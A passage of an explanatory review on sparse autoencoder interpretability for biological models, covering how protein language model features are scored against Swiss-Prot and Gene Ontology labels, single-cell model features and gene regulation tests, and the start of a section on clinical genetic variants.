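Protein databases can label a single position in a molecule, whereas a medical code usually describes a whole hospital stay. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists have recorded which positions in many of these chains bind zinc, carry a chemical modification or belong to a known structure. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's feature fires at the annotated positions, as well as whether its label suits the protein as a whole.

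Many of these labels come from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt database that people curate by hand. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) call it the gold standard. Its entries mark binding sites, short motifs and domains (parts of the chain that usually fold and work as a unit). The Gene Ontology describes proteins more broadly, with terms for what a protein does, which process it takes part in and where in the cell it works.

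Most of the research uses ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden amino acids in natural sequences. Its training included no labels for function or structure, so if one of its features matches a binding site, the model must have learned the pattern from sequences alone.

### How InterPLM scores a match

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and represents each amino acid as 320 numbers. Each layer has its own dictionary of 10,240 features. They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts in 50,000 proteins.

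They first scaled each feature so that its highest activation was 1. Next they tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, treating the feature as "on" wherever it exceeded the threshold. For each threshold they calculated:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{amino acids where the feature is on, inside the concept}}{\text{all amino acids where the feature is on}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains where the feature is on at least once}}{\text{all domains with the concept}}$$

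They combined the two into an F1 score in the usual way and kept whichever threshold gave the highest one.

Suppose five proteins each contain one copy of a domain, and each copy is 100 amino acids long. A feature might give these results at three of the thresholds:

| Threshold | On inside the domains | On elsewhere | Precision | Domains found | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
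| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The feature's score is 0.80, from the middle row. If recall counted amino acids too, it would be only 8 out of 500, and the feature's F1 would be about 0.03.

Simon and Zou count recall by domain because Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, while a feature may respond to just the few positions that identify it. One feature activates on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect on the 45 examples in the test set. Because the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, the feature's recall was only 0.011 by amino acid, but it was 1 by domain.

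The drawback of this choice is that a feature can reach full recall by activating on just one amino acid per domain. A feature with an F1 of 1 reliably indicates that the domain is present, but it may not show where the domain starts and ends, which a biologist needs to know to cut it out for an experiment.

### How many features matched

To guard against lucky matches among the roughly 4.4 million possible pairs in each layer, Simon and Zou split the proteins into two halves. They picked out the pairs that scored above 0.5 in one half and counted only those that did so again in the other. They ran the same procedure on ESM-2's individual neurons and on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights, for which they trained new autoencoders. The table gives the highest counts for any layer:

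| Matched against Swiss-Prot | Number that matched | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM-2 | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Features of ESM-2 | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| Features of shuffled ESM-2 | 0 of 10,240 | 0 |

The comparison with neurons somewhat favors the features, because there are 32 times as many of them and each is another chance to match. The shuffled network is a better control, since its dictionaries were just as large and matched no annotations. It still produced hundreds of features that fire on one kind of amino acid, such as glycine, because even a shuffled network receives the amino acids as input. So unlike a glycine feature, a binding-site feature is evidence that ESM-2 learned some biology.

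Larger models match more of the database. Parsan and colleagues applied the same scoring to two versions of ESM-2. They found features matching 233 of 476 concepts in the version with 3 billion parameters, compared with 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder, in the 8-million-parameter version that Simon and Zou had used. The larger model's features matched about three-quarters of the domains but only five or six of the 37 motifs. Counts from separate studies are hard to compare. *InterPLM* reported 143 concepts for the same small model, but it used a different autoencoder and a slightly different list of concepts.

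### Gene Ontology terms and automatic names

Onkar Gujral and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) trained autoencoders on ESM-2's representations of both whole proteins and single amino acids. Many of the whole-protein features were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, which came from every level of the hierarchy. The team also trained transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a representation. Both networks' features were easier to interpret than ESM-2's neurons.

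The hierarchy affects which label a feature gets. Suppose that a collection contains 400 transferases, which are enzymes that move chemical groups between molecules, and that 100 of them are protein kinases. A feature that fires on exactly those 100 has an F1 of 1 for "protein kinase activity". For "transferase activity" its precision is still 1, but its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.4. The narrower term is clearly the better label, though the broader one is also true of every protein on which the feature fires. (Researchers who study single-cell models usually tie features to these terms with enrichment tests instead.)

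Simon and Zou found that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across ESM-2's layers. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to describe the rest. Gujral and colleagues also used Claude this way, and it linked features to protein families such as NAD kinases and to roles such as smell and taste.

Simon and Zou tested their descriptions by using them to make predictions. They chose 1,200 features at random and showed Claude about 40 proteins for each, which activated the feature strongly, weakly or not at all. They also gave it the amino acids that had activated the feature and each protein's Swiss-Prot annotations. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly a new set of proteins would activate that feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72.

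This is a better test than the one for MedGemma's names for CT and MRI features, in which the judge saw the same images as the writer. But it checks only how strongly a feature fires at its peak on each protein, not where in the protein it fires. A feature might respond to one bend in the chain that all members of an enzyme family share. The description "fires on this family" would predict the peak well even though it leaves out the bend. Simon and Zou also left out features that fired strongly on too few proteins, which may be the hardest to describe.

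How well a description worked was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so descriptions can be useful for features that have no formal label. For example, one feature responds to a spiral structure that appears in proteins with various functions and has no Swiss-Prot label. Claude described it correctly, although its predictions for that feature were less accurate than for the clearest examples.

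Automatic naming has since been done at a larger scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from a newer protein model. GPT-5 agents described each feature and sorted the features into 14 categories, including 2,984 for ligand-binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function. Some of these features probably have no clear biological meaning, but the agents had to describe them anyway. A biologist would therefore want each name to pass a prediction test before using it.

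### When a feature fires and the database has no label

One InterPLM feature activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a large family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the scoring method counts the exception as a false positive.

Simon and Zou looked this protein up in InterPro, which combines information from several protein databases, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. So the feature had probably detected a real motif that Swiss-Prot had not labelled. They confirmed a missing peptidase S1 domain label in the same way. They used a third feature to suggest where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound, copying the binding sites from one labelled protein to similar positions in unlabelled ones. They say these suggestions need further validation.

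But many false positives occur because the label is narrower than the feature, not because an annotation is missing. Three other features all matched a type of beta barrel (a barrel-shaped structure) that bacteria use to take in nutrients, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The second and third scored lower because they also fire on other beta barrels. These extra firings count as mistakes under the narrow label but are correct under the broader label "beta barrel".

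An outside review of *InterPLM* on the site PREreview raises the question of whether the missing labels were hard to find. Biologists usually annotate a protein by running BLAST, a program that searches for similar sequences, and copying labels from the closest matches. UniProt also has a computer-annotated section, TrEMBL. If either would have supplied the Nudix label, the feature found a gap in Swiss-Prot that an existing tool could have filled. The objection is fair, and InterPro's entry strengthens it by showing that someone had already identified the motif. The feature would be more valuable for proteins that have no labelled relatives with similar sequences.

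*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), a later paper, partly addresses the objection by using structure. It started with 10,240 features and compared them with more than 20 sources of annotation. It also aligned the three-dimensional structures around the positions where a feature activates, to check whether the shape is the same each time. Proteins can keep a similar shape after their sequences have diverged, so this may find relatives that a sequence search would miss.

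The shapes for 615 features, or 6% of the dictionary, remained consistent even in unlabelled proteins from metagenomics, which reads DNA directly from samples such as soil or seawater. Silberg and colleagues used these features to match at least 8,077 such proteins to proteins that biologists had already characterised. They also identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies domains by structure.

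A CATH label counted as missing if a protein had the recognisable structural motif but no corresponding entry. The pipeline uses only computational checks, namely database matching, structural comparison and descriptions by a language model. These checks provide reasonably strong evidence for a missing CATH label, because CATH's topology labels describe shape. They would be much weaker evidence that the protein binds a certain molecule or speeds up a certain reaction, since proteins with similar shapes can have different functions. A biochemist would still have to test those functions in the laboratory.

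Missing labels also distort the scores. *RumiFold* (2026), which studies a language model that predicts how proteins fold, counts every missing Swiss-Prot annotation as a negative, so it describes its label scores as lower bounds. In the worked example above, the feature had a precision of 0.8 because two of its ten firings fell outside the labelled domains. If those two were in unlabelled copies of the domain, its precision would be 1.

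Some features have no plausible label in any database. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) discuss features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and treat them as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. This is sensible as long as nobody mistakes the hypothesis for an annotation. Database curators are probably best placed to act on features today, because they can check a suggested label against other sources and lose only a few minutes if it is wrong.

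### Changing a feature and changing a protein

All the evidence so far comes from association tests, but Simon and Zou also ran an intervention test. Three of their features fire on the repeating pattern in collagen, a structural protein in which every third amino acid is glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid in fifth place, and raised the three features only at the glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose at both positions. When they instead raised features that simply detect glycine, the prediction changed only at the altered position, as the features' labels imply.

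Simon and Zou chose this example because the result is easy to check, and they acknowledge that more complex biological concepts are still difficult. Parsan and colleagues tried something more ambitious with ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from ESM-2's representations. They found a feature that tracks how strongly amino acids repel water. Changing it increased the predicted water-exposed surface of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, by 31.5%, while the overall shape stayed roughly the same. They concede that a simple probe might have had the same effect.

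Both experiments show what a feature does inside a model, but a real protein might behave differently. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) compares the model's features with real proteins using deep mutational scanning, in which laboratories make many variants of a protein, each with a small change, and measure how well each one works. For each variant, the researchers checked whether features with labels such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site" were "silenced", meaning less active than in the normal protein.

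Proteins had lost more function when their variants silenced a feature at more positions. The features were learned without the laboratory measurements, so this is a real prediction. In five sets of measurements on kinases, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, where damage is already known to impair these enzymes.

This comes closer than steering to testing whether the label matches real biology, because it changes the protein itself and measures the outcome in a laboratory. The labels are still open to doubt, because a mutation that badly disrupts a protein may disturb ESM-2's whole representation and silence many features at once. The label "kinase domain" adds information only if the silencing of that feature predicts the damage better than the silencing of an arbitrary one.

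Named features also need testing on new data. *LAMBDA* tested a feature of Evo 2, a DNA model, that was supposed to detect viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, and found that it fired cleanly in some genomes and noisily in others.

### Training with the annotations

InterPLM brings in the database only after the features exist, and most of them end up without a Swiss-Prot label. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, use annotations during training. Like AlignSAE, their method reserves some features for known concepts and leaves the others free. Its loss has three parts:

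$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first part is the usual penalty for a poor copy of the representation.

The annotation part trains a predictor to estimate the probability that each concept applies, penalising wrong estimates much as AlignSAE's alignment term does. The reserved feature for a concept such as zinc binding then uses the same direction as the predictor, so it is in effect a probe with a permanent place in the dictionary. Training can adjust the feature's strength to improve the reconstruction, but cannot change its direction.

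The axiom part adds the ontology's own rules, such as the rule that anything that binds zinc ions also binds metal ions. ProtSAE represents each concept as a ball in the space of representations and penalises arrangements that break a rule, such as when a narrower concept's ball extends outside the broader concept's ball. It can also handle rules that combine two concepts or involve a relation between them.

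Liu and colleagues found that their autoencoder, like AlignSAE's, tended to rebuild the representation from its free features and make little use of the reserved ones. ProtSAE counters this by raising the activations of some reserved features. Suppose that the predictor gives zinc binding a probability above 50%, the zinc feature's activation is 0.2, and the free features average 0.6. ProtSAE then raises the zinc feature to 0.6, so that it has to contribute to the rebuilt representation.

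Liu and colleagues report that the reserved features match biological concepts more accurately than those of an ordinary autoencoder and predict protein function better at every level of sparsity tested. They also report that raising these features can steer a protein model's output towards a chosen function.

The disadvantage is that ProtSAE also learns from the database's gaps. If a protein contains a Nudix box that nobody has recorded, its label is 0, and training penalises the predictor for recognising the motif. InterPLM could find such omissions because its features were learned without the labels. With ProtSAE, a curator would have less reason to expect a feature to differ from the database. When a feature does match, it is also less clear how much of the concept was already in the protein model.

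### Splitting, absorption and lucky matches

Using a single F1 score means assuming that one feature corresponds to one concept, but sparse autoencoders often split a concept among several features. In InterPLM, three neighbouring features each respond to a slightly different part of the binding site in kinases. Simon and Zou regard this as useful specialisation, and Silberg and colleagues similarly argue that features can identify sub-domains that have no database entry. But each specialised feature may score badly against the broader concept, even if the features together cover it well.

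Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, offer a way to match several features to one concept. They developed it for image models, but it would work on any yes-or-no labels. The procedure picks the feature that best fits the concept, removes the cases that feature covers, and then picks the feature that best fits the remaining cases. It stops when adding another feature would no longer raise the combined F1.

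To see how this would work for proteins, suppose ten are kinases. Feature A fires on five of them, feature B on four others, and neither fires on anything else. Feature A alone has an F1 score of 0.67, and A and B together score 0.95. Feature C fires on the tenth kinase but also on five unrelated proteins. Adding it would lower the score to 0.80, so the procedure stops at two features. In the image experiments, combinations like this consistently matched human labels better than single features did. On bird photographs, they still scored well below probes trained on the full representation, so the matched features were missing some of the information.

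More candidates also produce more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues found that even an autoencoder with random weights matched concepts better as its dictionary grew, so they subtract the random version's score. *RumiFold* includes a similar control for proteins. Of its features, 13.7% received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary, so chance explains only a small part of the total. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain from a few amino acids, much like the tyrosine recombinase feature.

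A match that isn't due to chance can still be misleading. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matched features responded. With one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better but responded worse to the edits. On photographs of everyday scenes, dictionaries that matched the labels better generally did not respond better to the edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on proteins, but these results are a reason not to assume that the dictionary with the most Swiss-Prot matches is the best.

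Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A dictionary might have a general feature for kinases and a special one for one subfamily. The special feature's direction can include everything the general feature would have contributed. Training penalises every active feature, so leaving the general one off for that subfamily reduces the penalty. A biologist who used the general feature to search for kinases would then miss the whole subfamily without any sign that it was missing.

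### Do the features form a hierarchy?

Absorption matters especially for the Gene Ontology, in which a narrow term implies all the broader terms above it. Gujral and colleagues found features that match terms at every level, but this does not mean that the features form the same hierarchy. That would require, for example, the "kinase" feature to fire whenever the "protein kinase" feature does.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this idea on images with six types of autoencoder. They linked features into hierarchies based on how often one is active when another is, then checked whether the links made sense. A standard autoencoder did fairly well in some respects, as about a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy and the specific features under each general one tended to be similar. But most of the hierarchies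 had only two levels, far fewer than the Gene Ontology has.

Even when a general feature and a specific one were both active, the general one was often weaker when the specific one was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It could leave a "kinase" feature active but below the threshold that a researcher had chosen for matching.

Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder didn't solve the problem. One design guaranteed that general and specific features were active together, but the supposedly specific features were usually no more specific than the general ones. Sometimes the hierarchy reflected the model's training data instead of the world. For example, a feature for "pool" sat above both swimming pools and billiards, presumably because the image model had learned from captions that use the same word for both.

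These results come from images and may not hold for proteins. Still, the main trends held across three quite different image models, which suggests that they come from how sparse autoencoders train. Parsan and colleagues had already used the large version of ESM-2 to test an autoencoder design meant to encourage hierarchy. It matched 233 Swiss-Prot concepts, the same number as the ordinary design. That count does not show whether the hierarchical design's general features stay active alongside its specific ones.

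Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing the sparsity requirement, since a dictionary with more active features and a consistent structure could be more useful than a sparser one without that structure. They also propose fixing the top levels of a hierarchy in advance and letting training discover the rest. Biologists are unusually well placed to try this, because the Gene Ontology already supplies the top levels and ProtSAE provides a way to build the ontology's rules into training.

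Results can also vary between training runs. Parsan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, citing evidence that autoencoders can learn different features from the same data. Grandien and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders three times and found that the number of features in the hierarchies and the number of links changed little. This suggests that the overall structure is stable, but it doesn't show that each run learned the same features.

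"Feature 939", unlike a Gene Ontology identifier, refers to one row of one dictionary and may mean something unrelated after retraining. A more durable finding would be that some feature matches the Nudix box in every run, whatever its number. Until researchers have checked this for the concept they care about, anyone who relies on a named feature should keep the exact autoencoder and protein model and record the database release.

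## Single-cell models: pathway names without gene regulation

Cells control which proteins they make by adjusting how active their genes are. They copy an active gene into RNA, so the number of RNA copies is a rough measure of the gene's activity, or expression. Single-cell sequencing counts these copies separately for each cell.

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on about 30 million and 33 million such cells. Geneformer receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by how active each one is compared with its usual level, while scGPT receives a value for each gene. Both learn by predicting parts of a cell's data from the rest. In the single-author preprint *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of both models and tested whether the SAE features capture which genes control which.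 Many features could be labelled with a biological process, but very few passed the test for gene regulation.

### Genes that rise and fall together

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity tends to rise and fall together. One gene regulates another if changing the first changes the activity of the second. Much of this regulation depends on transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to DNA and turn other genes up or down.

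Suppose genes T, A and B are all active in half of a sample of cells and all inactive in the other half. At least three arrangements would produce this pattern:

| Arrangement | If someone reduces T | If someone reduces A |
|---|---|---|
| T activates both A and B | A and B fall | T and B stay the same |
| T activates A, which activates B | A and B fall | B falls, T stays the same |
| A activates T, which activates B | B falls, A stays the same | T and B fall |

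A model could predict B perfectly from A under all three arrangements, so its training would not favor the true one. Researchers have to reduce one gene's expression in living cells and measure the other genes to find out which arrangement is true.

### How a feature gets its name

Kendiukhov's autoencoders keep the 32 most active features for each gene in a cell and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers has a dictionary of 4,608 features, and each of scGPT's 12 layers has one of 2,048. In total, 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features fired at least once, and anyone can browse them in two online atlases.

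The first figure, 82,525, mostly reflects the dictionary size that Kendiukhov chose, since 18 dictionaries of 4,608 features make 82,944. Kendiukhov takes it as evidence that Geneformer represents at least that many concepts, but the same concept may appear in several layers.

To name a feature, Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes on which it was most active with five databases. The Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by the process or pathway they take part in. STRING records which proteins interact, and TRRUST records which genes each transcription factor controls. For example, one feature matched terms for cell division, and its top genes include MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, which are active in dividing cells.

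Some overlap between a list of genes and a term will happen by luck. An enrichment test measures how surprising the overlap would be if the 20 genes came from a random draw. Suppose there are 20,000 genes and a term covers 200 of them, or 1%. A random list of 20 would then share 0.2 genes with the term on average. The chance of sharing at least four is:

$$P(\text{at least } 4) = \sum_{k=4}^{20} \frac{\binom{200}{k}\binom{19{,}800}{20-k}}{\binom{20{,}000}{20}} \approx 0.00004$$

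The top of the fraction counts the ways to draw *k* genes from the term and the rest from elsewhere, and the bottom counts all possible draws of 20. The chance falls quickly as the overlap grows:

| Shared genes | Chance with a random list |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 0.004% |

Four shared genes would be strong evidence if there were only one term to test. But with 5,000 terms of this size, a random gene list would match an average of 0.2 of them this well, so almost one in five meaningless features would get a name.

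Kendiukhov therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the average share of false matches at 5% or less. With 5,000 terms, a feature's only good match would need a probability of arising by chance of at most 0.05 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00001. Four shared genes would no longer be enough, but five would. The cutoff is looser when a feature has several good matches, so its tenth-best match can have a probability ten times as high.

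### What the names are worth

After the correction, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one term. The difference doesn't show that Geneformer learned more biology, because its autoencoders had larger dictionaries and were trained on different cells. Geneformer's were trained on K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells, and scGPT's on immune, kidney and lung cells.

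A name also describes only part of a feature. If a feature shares five of its top 20 genes with a term, the term doesn't cover the other 15.

A more serious problem is that Kendiukhov reports no results for an untrained network. Simon and Zou ran this control for proteins, and their shuffled model matched no Swiss-Prot annotations. An untrained Geneformer might do better because its input already ranks the genes, with those unusually active in K562 cells near the top. If several of these genes belong to one pathway, a feature that only detected a high position could be labeled with that pathway's name.

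*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a post in a thesis log, reports that 64% of SAE features from another single-cell model, AIDO.Cell, matched a Gene Ontology term, compared with about 34% of the model's neurons. But independent component analysis, an older and simpler way to split up a representation, found terms almost exactly as specific. The names are therefore better evidence that the model's representations contain biological information than that an SAE is the best way to extract it.

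Earlier papers laid much of the groundwork for what Kendiukhov describes as the first systematic use of SAEs on single-cell foundation models. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) introduced a tool that automatically links features to gene sets. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on scGPT and on a smaller model, scVI.

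Claye and colleagues also chose more carefully which genes to use when naming a feature. For each cell where the feature was active, they found the most similar cells where it was off. They then replaced one gene's value at a time with its value in the similar cells, and scored the gene by how far the feature's activation fell. A fall from 5 to 2, for example, gave a score of 3. This separates genes that drive the feature from genes that only tend to be active in the same cells.

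An immunologist then tried to interpret 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret, but for nearly half of them, neither the immunologist nor the enrichment test gave an interpretation. Some of these features may be meaningless, but the databases also have gaps. Of the 1,200 genes that scGPT took as input, 270 had no biological process listed in the Gene Ontology. Claye and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers find only the biology that others have already catalogued.

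The immunologist's labels could also be more useful than the ontology's. One scVI feature matched the ontology term "positive regulation of immune response", which applies to many kinds of cell. The immunologist thought the feature probably represented plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a specific type of immune cell.

An unnamed feature may also have nothing to do with biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found technical signals as well as biological ones in Geneformer, scGPT and a third model. Technical signals, like the rulers in skin photographs, come from how the data were produced. A pathway database has no term for the way a laboratory prepared its cells. Changing the features that carry these signals reduced the unwanted effects, so a feature can be useful without a pathway name.

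### Removing a feature

Kendiukhov's second test checked whether features affect the model's output in the way their names suggest. For each of 50 well-annotated features in one of Geneformer's later layers, Kendiukhov set the feature to zero and let the remaining layers run. The score for each feature compares the average change in output for genes covered by its name with the average change for all other genes:

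$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\lvert \text{average change for named genes} \rvert}{\lvert \text{average change for other genes} \rvert}$$

The median score was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. So removing a feature usually affected the named genes more than the others.

This test intervenes on the model, but it is easy to pass. A feature is named after the genes on which it is most active, so removing it directly changes the model's representation of those same genes. Averaging can also exaggerate the score, because opposite changes in unrelated genes cancel out. If one gene's output rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, their average change is zero. The highest score, 114.5, belonged to a feature whose average effect on other genes was only 0.002.

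In scGPT the median score was 0.98, and no feature scored above 2. This is weak evidence either way on whether the names matter to how scGPT uses its features, because Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' original expression values and gave every gene a value of 1 instead. The features may have failed the test because the model received unrealistic cells.

Removing one feature at a time can also miss effects that several features share. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed three Geneformer features at once, all from the same pathway. On average, the combined effect was only 59% of the sum of the three separate effects. The features overlap, so a pathway's name may describe a group of features better than any one of them.

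In the same study, 8 (40%) of the 20 features with the most effects on later layers had no name. Kendiukhov takes this as a warning against studying only named features, which is good advice. But about 46% of all the features had no name, so the most influential ones were no less likely than the others to have a name.

Researchers can also amplify features. When Kendiukhov amplified three features in Geneformer's last layer, the output moved slightly towards that of mature cells for every immature cell tested. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that amplifying and suppressing a "viral defense" feature in AIDO.Cell had opposite effects on predicted gene expression. It also describes a combination of features that moved the model's output for one type of T cell towards that of another. These results are more favourable than those of Kendiukhov's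 knockdown test, but they are changes in a model's output, not in real cells.

### Knocking down a gene

The third test used real cells in which researchers had knocked down one gene at a time, meaning they had reduced its activity. They used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which stops a cell from copying a chosen gene into RNA. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer 20 cells from each of 100 gene knockdowns, 48 of which targeted transcription factors in TRRUST.

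The first step was to find features whose activation differed between knockdown cells and untouched cells. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns. It would help to know how often a feature also appears to change in 20 untouched cells picked at random.

Kendiukhov then checked whether the changed features matched known gene regulation. If a transcription factor controls certain genes, knocking it down should change features whose top genes include them. Kendiukhov tested this with another enrichment test, using each factor's targets in TRRUST as the term. Only 3 of the 48 factors (about 6%) passed, while the study's goal was at least 30%, or 15 factors. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or three would be expected to pass.

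In this test, Geneformer did not have to predict the response to the knockdown, because its input came from cells that had already responded. Even so, its features rarely grouped a factor's known targets together.

Kendiukhov then retrained the autoencoders on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from several tissues, in case K562 cells alone were too uniform. This time five factors passed in the same layer, but none were among the original three. This looks more like chance than a sign that Geneformer has learned a small set of factors.

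The evidence is too weak to support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the problem lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoders. The second attempt used different cells but kept the same autoencoder design and the same list of targets. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links, and some of those may not operate in K562 cells. The test also covered few genes, since each knockdown changed an average of 2.5 features and each feature had a list of 20 genes. A transcription factor whose targets were spread over many features could easily fail the test.

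A companion study, Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), avoids some of these problems by checking which genes changed after each knockdown instead of relying on TRRUST. It examined attention, the part of a model that sets how much the representation of one gene draws on those of others. Some researchers treat strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Geneformer's attention predicted the changed genes with an AUROC of 0.70, the same as a simple correlation between the genes' expression levels.

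Ranking genes by how much their expression varies between cells is much simpler and did better, with an AUROC of 0.88, even though it ignores which gene was knocked out. Adding attention to a model that already used such simple measurements did not improve it. In a retinal cell line, attention beat correlation, 0.75 to 0.66, but variation alone reached 0.87.

Work by a different researcher on a different model also adds a little support. In *Dissecting AIDO.Cell*, the log that reported the 64% figure, Yanovsky (2026) found no sign that the model encodes the direction from a transcription factor to its targets, but tested only one factor, TBX21.

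### Choosing a drug target

A correct pathway name can mislead a biologist who wants to know which gene to block. Suppose a feature is more active in diseased cells than in healthy ones. Its top genes include A and B from the earlier example, and an enrichment test correctly names it "inflammatory response". The biologist wants to reduce B, which damages the tissue, and a drug that blocks A already exists.

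If A activates B, the drug might work. If T activates both, blocking A leaves B as active as before, and T is the better target. The feature would have the same top genes and the same name in both cases. The name correctly describes what the genes have in common, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

The name is still useful for choosing experiments. Instead of testing 20,000 genes, the biologist could start with the 20 on the feature's list and the transcription factors known to control them. Knocking each one down in relevant cells would show whether B falls, and the biologist would base the decision on those results.

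### Teaching models about regulation

Kendiukhov suggests including knockdowns or similar interventions in a model's initial training, so that training rewards separating cause from correlation. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) describes a model that learned from CRISPRi experiments on about 60,500 K562 cells, and claims that regulatory relationships can be recovered by measuring how small changes in the model's input affect its output. This claim doesn't contradict Kendiukhov's result, because Geneformer learned from expression data without being trained on the effects of knockdowns.

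Another option is to supply the links directly. *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer* (2026) uses lists of transcription factors and their targets to restrict which genes can exchange information through attention. This builds the lists' omissions into the model, just as ProtSAE builds in the omissions of its protein annotations. If a real link is missing from the lists, the restriction may prevent the model from using it.

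Training on knockdowns does not guarantee good predictions for new genes. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, tested systems that take representations from an existing single-cell model and learn from knockdowns to predict how cells will respond. One of them used scGPT. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the measured changes across genes, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

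| Method | All new knockdowns | Knockdowns unlike any in training |
|---|---|---|
| System using scGPT | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Linear model with the same inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |
| Average training response every time | 0.257 | 0.073 |

The scGPT system did slightly worse than the linear model overall. On unfamiliar responses, it did no better than giving the same answer every time. A system using a different model beat its linear counterpart overall but also did poorly on unfamiliar responses. Zhang and colleagues left the original models unchanged and trained only the part that makes the predictions, so they did not test Kendiukhov's suggestion.

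They did find a way to estimate which predictions a biologist can trust, which is to measure the distance between the predicted response and the nearest response in the training data. For example, the systems predicted the effect of knocking down RPL6 well, because the training data included similar genes that also help build ribosomes. The systems did badly on SNAPC5, whose real response was unlike any in the training data.

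Predictions closer to a known response were usually more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.81). A biologist could use closeness to decide which predictions to follow up, without naming any of the model's features. But this favours responses that resemble ones already measured, so a prediction of something new would usually still need its own knockdown experiment.

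## Genetic variants: from a DNA model's embedding to clinical evidence

Knockdown experiments reduce the activity of a whole gene, but many inherited diseases result from a change to a single letter of DNA. Geneticists call such a change a variant. Everyone has millions of variants, nearly all harmless, so a doctor who sequences a sick child's DNA has to work out whether any of the child's variants is causing the illness.

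Laboratories share their conclusions in ClinVar, a public database that classifies variants on a scale from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). Often the evidence is too weak to decide, and the variant is listed as a "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS). Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that about 90% of ClinVar's missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another, are VUSs.

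A variant's classification affects medical care. A woman with a pathogenic variant in BRCA1, a gene that helps cells repair DNA, has a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so she may choose extra screening or preventive surgery. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) in the same gene is not a good reason for either.

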